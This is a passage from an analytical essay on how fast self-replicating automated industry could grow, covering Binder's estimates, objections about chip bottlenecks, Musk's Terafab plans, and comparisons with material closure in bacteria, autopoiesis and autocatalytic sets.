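How much it would take to replace people is very uncertain. Binder's estimate of the computing power needed to match a human brain comes from a source that gives a plausible range of four orders of magnitude. If robots cost ten times as much and replacing workers took ten times as much computing, growth would fall from 0.79 to 0.46 a year, which is still a doubling every year and a half. The result is therefore fairly insensitive to the price of robots and depends far more on the assumption that they can do the work at all.

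Power matters more. With solar panels and four hours of battery storage, Binder's estimate of the growth rate falls to 0.45. A reader pointed out that four hours is not nearly enough, and Binder agreed. An industry running only on solar power would therefore need more batteries and grow even more slowly.

These rates describe an economy already devoted to making machines. Machinery is 1.1% of American output today and would have to be about 17%. The second part of Binder's series therefore models an automated sector that starts from nothing and grows from its own output plus a share of the existing economy's. With growth rate g, capital worth k times yearly output, and a share s diverted into the sector, its output matches the existing economy's after:

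years = ln(1 + g × k ÷ s) ÷ g

If g is 0.59, k is 1.7 and s is 10%, this takes about four years. Doubling s, the diverted share, to 20% saves only about one year. The third part raises the long-run growth estimate to a doubling every four to eight months, partly by choosing the cheapest way of making each product from any US table since 1947. The broad categories especially affect that method, because "electronics" in 1947 meant vacuum tubes.

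### Objections to fast growth

Chips are the most contested bottleneck. One commenter on Binder's series argued that doubling the output of cutting-edge chips every year could be very hard. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the equipment a growing economy needs and that companies can make up for long delays by starting more plants, but he conceded that a bottleneck might be hidden inside a larger industry.

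Binder's point about delays is sound within its assumptions. TSMC's proposed Texas plant would start construction in 2027, begin commercial operation in 2031 and reach full operation in 2032. By his rule, money spent evenly over four years waits two years on average. Even if every building took that long and other equipment took six months, his growth rate would be 0.46. But this assumes that companies can order twice as many tools every 18 months, and the five-year queue for gas turbines suggests that they can't.

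The economists Jones and Tonetti make this objection more generally. In their model every task is essential, so the scarcest tasks limit total production, even if the output of others is infinite. Binder answers that workers freed from other jobs could do the tasks that resist automation. If people still had to do one task in twenty, production could grow 20-fold before workers ran out.

Twenty-fold growth is only 4.3 doublings, or about five years at Binder's rate of 0.59 a year. It also requires former lorry drivers to learn the remaining jobs in that time. That seems feasible if the remaining task is stacking shelves, but if it is polishing EUV mirrors, the task would limit chip production long before the economy had grown 20-fold.

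The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) criticises earlier forecasts for assuming that doubling capital always doubles output. If the return is even slightly lower, growth eventually slows. It also raises the problem of who would buy so much output. The assumption about returns seems fair for factories that copy themselves, since two identical factories with enough ore and power should make twice as much as one. Demand is a better objection to GDP forecasts than to claims about what machines can physically do. Binder also expects rival countries and companies to reinvest most of their output anyway.

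In *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), one of the forecasts under criticism, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reviewed nine arguments against explosive growth and found most unlikely to be decisive. They considered such growth plausible if AI could broadly replace human labour, but thought high confidence unwarranted, partly because of physical bottlenecks in production. Binder's tables have since made those bottlenecks easier to study, but are not detailed enough to show individual parts.

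### What companies have started and what they have announced

Elon Musk's companies have the most ambitious plans to put the production of chips, robots and power under one owner. In March 2026, Musk announced Terafab, a joint project of Tesla, SpaceX and xAI. The Tech Portal's *Elon Musk is bringing in Tesla, SpaceX, xAI together* (2026) reports that Terafab would combine chip design, lithography, fabrication, memory, packaging and testing in one facility. Output would start at 100,000 wafers a month and grow to one million.

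By early December 2026, construction had begun but the plant was not finished. Jalopnik reported that SpaceX began building a research facility at Tesla's Austin site in April. In August, SpaceX and Tesla chose Grimes County, Texas, for the main plant, which would make chips for Tesla's Optimus robots and Cybercab taxis and for data centres in space (Stimson, *SpaceX and Tesla choose Texas for AI chip manufacturing plant*, 2026). Origo's *Megkezdődött Elon Musk gigantikus chipgyárának építése, ez lehet a világ legnagyobb épülete* (2026) cites construction data that list the first phase as starting in October. In December, Graves reported that the project had broken ground and that its permits were advancing.

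The budget looks small for the stated output. At $25–35 billion for every 20,000 wafers a month, capacity for 100,000 wafers a month would cost $125–175 billion. SpaceX's county filing gives a figure of $55 billion, which could rise to $119 billion. The $16.8 billion first phase would not pay for even one 20,000-wafer unit, unless it covers only the buildings. Musk's long-term goal is to make enough chips each year to draw a trillion watts, which would fill about 83 million of Binder's servers. With their data centres, these would cost $35 trillion a year at current prices, more than the annual output of the US economy.

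Musk says his companies will build and run the plant themselves, although Intel is a partner and TSMC might lease parts of it. Gas generators would supply the power. The announced list covers the steps of making chips, but not the manufacture of lithography machines, wafers or resists. Terafab would therefore correspond to the chip-plant step in the estimate above, and most of its equipment would still come from outside.

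Plans for robots and the Moon are further from closure. Tesla said in January 2026 that it would turn part of its Fremont car factory into an Optimus plant, with a long-term goal of one million robots a year, but the plant could still buy its chips, magnets and production machinery elsewhere. In February, Musk wrote that SpaceX had shifted its focus to building a "self-growing city" on the Moon, perhaps within ten years. That resembles the NASA team's seed, but it came without a parts list or mass budget from which to calculate a closure ratio. Musk intended about 80% of Terafab's output for use in space, so a lunar city that used those chips would be importing vitamin parts from Texas.

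## How closed living organisms are

None of the factories and robots described so far can make all of their own parts, but bacteria routinely do. They are the clearest evidence that a very small system can have high material closure. But organisms also depend on imports, including some working parts as well as raw materials.

### What three organisms make and import

Biologists find out what a microbe has to import by leaving substances out of its growth medium and seeing whether it still grows. *Cross-feeding enables robust coexistence between four bacterial species* describes a bacterium that needed vitamins and amino acids as well as glucose and salts. The researchers prepared 20 media, each lacking a different amino acid, to find out which of them the bacterium could not make.

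Common laboratory strains of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* grow on glucose and mineral salts alone. The minimal cell JCVI-syn3.0 needs many more nutrients supplied. Researchers at the J. Craig Venter Institute made it by removing genes from *Mycoplasma mycoides*, a bacterium that infects goats, until they could remove hardly any more without stopping or badly slowing its growth. Mushegian, Yamamoto and colleagues (2026) write in *Minimal organism JCVI-syn3.0, an engineered derivative of Mycoplasma mycoides* that it has 438 genes for proteins and 35 for RNA, and that it is still the smallest bacterium that can live in a rich medium without host cells.

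The best list of imports is for syn3A, a sturdier version of syn3.0 with 19 genes put back. *Essential metabolism for a minimal cell* (Breuer, Earnest and colleagues, 2019) reconstructs its metabolism and gives the gene counts for both bacteria in the table. The table leaves out water and oxygen.

| Organism | Genes for proteins | Made inside | Imported |
|---|---|---|---|
| *E. coli* | 4,637 | All 20 amino acids, building blocks of DNA and RNA, fats, the vitamins it needs | Glucose, ammonium, phosphate, sulphate, metal salts |
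| Minimal cell (syn3A) | 452 | DNA, RNA, proteins, most membrane fats | Glucose, amino acids, building blocks of DNA and RNA, fatty acids, glycerol, cholesterol, vitamins, salts |
| Human | about 20,000 | 11 amino acids, building blocks of DNA and RNA, most fats, cholesterol, vitamin D (in sunlight) | Food for energy, 9 amino acids, 2 fatty acids, 12 other vitamins, minerals |

*E. coli* makes all 20 of the standard amino acids, so its closure by this measure is 100%. Humans make 11 of them, or 55%, and the minimal cell makes almost none. The human figure overstates closure, because the body makes two of the 11, tyrosine and cysteine, from other amino acids that it has to get from food.

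Closure by mass depends on which stage of production one counts. The minimal cell assembles all of its own proteins, DNA and RNA, so its closure is close to 100% for finished molecules but very low for the building blocks of those molecules.

Even *E. coli* is not fully closed by the standard for factories, which counts anything another factory has processed as an import. It gets both its carbon and its energy from glucose, which plants made. *E. coli* therefore resembles a workshop that makes all its own parts but buys metal bars and fuel. Cyanobacteria come closer to full closure because they live by photosynthesis, and many need only light, water, carbon dioxide and salts.

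Cells can make so many kinds of parts because they make all their proteins with the same type of machine, the ribosome. It joins the same 20 amino acids in the order a gene specifies. Ribosomes also make the 50 or so proteins that each ribosome contains. Making a new kind of protein usually takes a new gene but no new machine, so the list of parts does not keep growing as it can in a factory, where a new part may need a new machine with new parts of its own.

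Humans have to import vitamins. An adult needs about 130 mg of them a day, roughly 0.03% of the dry mass of their food. A person needs only about 0.07 g of vitamin B12 over 80 years, but making it takes some 30 enzymes, and among living things only microbes can do it. *E. coli* can't make B12 from scratch, but it can live without it because it has a second enzyme for making the amino acid methionine that doesn't need B12. This enzyme is so slow that the cell needs a lot of it.

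### Fewer genes, more imports

Removing a gene can force a cell to import something new, or to import a more finished form of something it already imports. The minimal cell Syn3A uses thiamine (vitamin B1) with two phosphate groups attached. Its designers removed the gene for the enzyme that attaches them, so Breuer and colleagues conclude that the cell probably has to import the finished form. It also imports coenzyme A, which several of its enzymes need, because it cannot build the complete molecule from simpler ingredients. Syn3A has 57 genes for moving substances through its membrane and only 31 for biosynthesis.

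The related bacterium *Mesoplasma florum* shows the same pattern. It has about 680 genes for proteins. *Genome‐scale metabolic modeling reveals key features of a minimal gene set* models its metabolism with transport reactions that handle 84 substances outside the cell.

The size of a minimal genome depends on what the surroundings provide. Mushegian and colleagues point out that a different medium may require a different set of genes. The minimal cell would die in a medium of only glucose and salts, which is enough for *E. coli*.

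More genes do not guarantee fewer imports, though. Humans have over four times as many protein-coding genes as *E. coli*, but most of these genes do other jobs, such as building and running a body with many kinds of cell. Humans still carry the remains of a gene for the last enzyme needed to make vitamin C. Losing the enzyme presumably did little harm because fruit and vegetables supplied enough of the vitamin.

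The energy needed to make amino acids does not fully explain which ones animals stopped making. According to *ATP requirements for growth reveal the bioenergetic impact of mitochondrial symbiosis*, the ones mammals must get from food include some that take the least energy to make and some that take the most. Importing ready-made molecules can also save a lot of time. *E. coli* divides about every 20 minutes in a rich broth, compared with roughly once an hour in glucose and salts.

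Some cells have given up far more. Quanta Magazine's *A Cell So Minimal That It Challenges Definitions of Life* (2025) describes Sukunaarchaeum, a microbe whose genome has only 238,000 base pairs, less than half as many as that of syn3.0. More than half of the genome is for copying itself, and it has no recognisable genes for processing nutrients. *Carsonella ruddii*, a bacterium that lives in sap-feeding insects, has an even smaller genome. It still makes amino acids and vitamins for its host but has lost much of its ability to reproduce. Sukunaarchaeum resembles a robot that assembles copies of itself from supplied modules, while *Carsonella* resembles a parts supplier.

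Sukunaarchaeum is known only from its DNA, and nobody has seen the cell. Many of its genes match nothing in the databases, and there is a slim chance that some are metabolic genes that have changed too much to be recognized.

The minimal cell's list of imports is also uncertain. Researchers grew syn3A in a broth whose exact composition they did not know, and 91 of the cell's genes had no clear function. Some substances in the broth may be unnecessary. *A tuneable minimal cell membrane reveals that two lipid species suffice* reports that when the cell was given only cholesterol and one phospholipid, a common membrane fat, it still made two other phospholipids itself.

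### Autopoiesis

The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela introduced the term autopoiesis, from the Greek for "self-production", in 1971. An autopoietic system is a network of processes that produces its own components. These components keep the network running and form the system's boundary. In a cell, for example, enzymes help make the membrane that keeps them together.

A car plant is allopoietic, meaning it produces something other than itself. An autopoietic system does not have to reproduce. A mule, for example, maintains its body for decades but is almost always sterile.

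An autopoietic system can take some of its materials from outside. Freitas and Merkle quote six criteria from Maturana and Varela, one of which allows the system to make its boundary from outside elements that enter and then change or join with others. The minimal cell's membrane, which takes up cholesterol from the broth, fits this description. Another criterion requires the system to produce its remaining components, except for "necessary permanent constitutive components" that help produce others.

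The standard for calling a system autopoietic, or self-producing, can be quite low. Ellery describes micelles, tiny clusters of soap-like molecules, as a minimal example because they can grow and split, although they carry no genetic information.

In *Self-sustaining living habitats in extraterrestrial environments*, Wordsworth and Cockell (2024) imagine a much more ambitious system, in which photosynthetic organisms live in space behind a translucent wall a few centimetres thick that they grow themselves. Ultraviolet light and tiny meteorites would wear the wall down, so the organisms would have to keep renewing it. The habitat would also need material from outside to grow. Wordsworth and Cockell find no physical law against this, and they consider most proposed self-copying probes significantly more complex than the habitat, partly because the probes need semiconductors. Nobody has built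 such a habitat, so their case rests on calculations and the known properties of biological materials.

### Autocatalytic sets

A catalyst speeds up a chemical reaction and is still there afterwards. In 1971 the biologist Stuart Kauffman introduced the idea of autocatalytic sets, groups of molecules that catalyse one another's production. Hordijk (2023) gives a formal definition in *A Concise and Formal Definition of RAF Sets and the RAF Algorithm*. It starts from a food set, the substances that the surroundings provide. A set of reactions is autocatalytic if it meets two conditions:

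- Every ingredient is in the food set, or the reactions can build it from the food.
- Every reaction has at least one catalyst that is in the food set or that the reactions can build from the food.

Suppose that the food set consists of A, B and C, and that there are three reactions:

| Reaction | Catalyst |
|---|---|
| A + B → X | Z |
| B + C → Y | X |
| A + Y → Z | X |

The food is enough to make X and Y, and A and Y then make Z. The set therefore makes both of its catalysts, X and Z, so it is autocatalytic.

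At the start there is no X or Z, so the first reaction has to happen slowly without a catalyst. The X it makes speeds up the other two reactions, which produce Z, and Z then speeds up the first reaction. Similarly, the first chipmakers had to start without chips.

If C is no longer available, the second reaction stops, leaving no Y to make Z. Without Z, the first reaction has no catalyst. Hordijk's algorithm detects this by repeatedly deleting reactions that lack an ingredient or a catalyst, and here it deletes all three reactions.

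Adding Z to the food set would save the first reaction, because a catalyst can be food. *Autocatalytic networks in cognition and the origin of culture* (2017) states this rule. The rule makes the definition very permissive, because any reactions that can get their ingredients from the food will qualify if every catalyst is also food. *Minimality in Reflexive and Stoichiometric Autocatalysis* (2026) similarly proves that any set of reactions that can run on the food becomes autocatalytic under some choice of catalysts. Experiments can show which molecules catalyse which reactions, but whoever uses the definition has to decide what counts as food.

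The definition also covers only qualitative closure, not quantitative or throughput closure.

### Closure of constraints

Maël Montévil and Matteo Mossio proposed a different account in 2015. *The Causal Closure of Physics in Real World Contexts* (2020) quotes their distinction between processes, which are changes in a system open to matter and energy, and constraints, which act on processes while staying the same. A blood vessel, for example, directs the flow of blood without changing, but over longer periods it needs repair. That repair depends on the heart and lungs, which need blood vessels. Constraints are closed when they depend on and maintain one another in this way.

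Matter can flow through an autonomous system all the time. *A Matter of Time* (2026) describes autonomy as closure of the relations that maintain the system's constraints, combined with openness to materials. For example, a person remains the same organism while replacing most of the atoms in their body.

A car's cylinders constrain the explosion of fuel so that it produces motion. But as *Is the Emergence of Life an Expected Phase Transition* (2024) points out, cars do not build their own constraints, so they are not closed. A candle is a less obvious case because its processes sustain each other, with the flame melting the wax that feeds it. According to *Studying self-organisation across the biosphere with process-enablement graphs* (2024), this does not necessarily make the constraints closed. The wick guides the wax to the flame, but the flame burns the wick and does not make a new one.

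The theoretical biologist Robert Rosen set a stricter condition, which *Life as Plasmas* (2026) describes alongside closure of constraints. He argued that an organism must itself produce every "efficient cause" it needs, meaning whatever does the making rather than the material used.

### Whether a chip can be food

Suppose a 100-ton factory makes all of its own parts except 10 kg of chips. Its ore and sunlight correspond to an organism's food, and its machines to the organism's catalysts or constraints.

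Hordijk's algorithm keeps the whole factory if chips count as food, meaning inputs supplied from outside. Otherwise, it deletes every process that needs a chip, then every process that depends on the products of those already deleted. If every machine has a chip in its controls, this deletes the whole factory.

The best argument for treating chips as food is that organisms also import working parts. The body builds vitamin B12 into enzymes rather than using it as fuel or bulk material. There it takes part in the same reaction repeatedly, much as a chip controls a machine for years. Humans still count as producing themselves even though they import B12, and a factory that builds imported chips into its own controllers is doing something similar.

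A chip fits the definition of a constraint well, because it directs other processes and keeps its form while doing so. It helps maintain the factory, but nothing in the factory helps produce more chips. Even if the other machines maintained one another, the chips would remain outside that network. Maturana and Varela's exception for permanent components hardly applies, because chips eventually fail and the factory has to replace them.

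Counting working parts as food also makes the test far too easy. Columbia's robots would then pass because ready-made modules would count as food, and Freitas and Gilbreath's fuse-inserting robot would pass because robots without fuses would.

The comparison with B12 still seems strong enough that importing chips should not by itself rule out self-production. A factory that continuously made and replaced nearly all of its other components would be producing itself in much the same sense as a human body does. It would lack full material closure, because it would eventually stop working without chip deliveries. The robots that assemble supplied modules neither produce themselves in this sense nor have full material closure.

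A mass ratio doesn't show whether a system produces itself. The factory's closure is 99.99% whether a chip counts as food or as a component, and it would be the same if the factory made its own chips and imported 10 kg of salt. A system with a low ratio can still produce itself. The minimal cell imports most of its mass as ready-made building blocks, but it makes its own ribosomes and enzymes and uses them to build the next cell.
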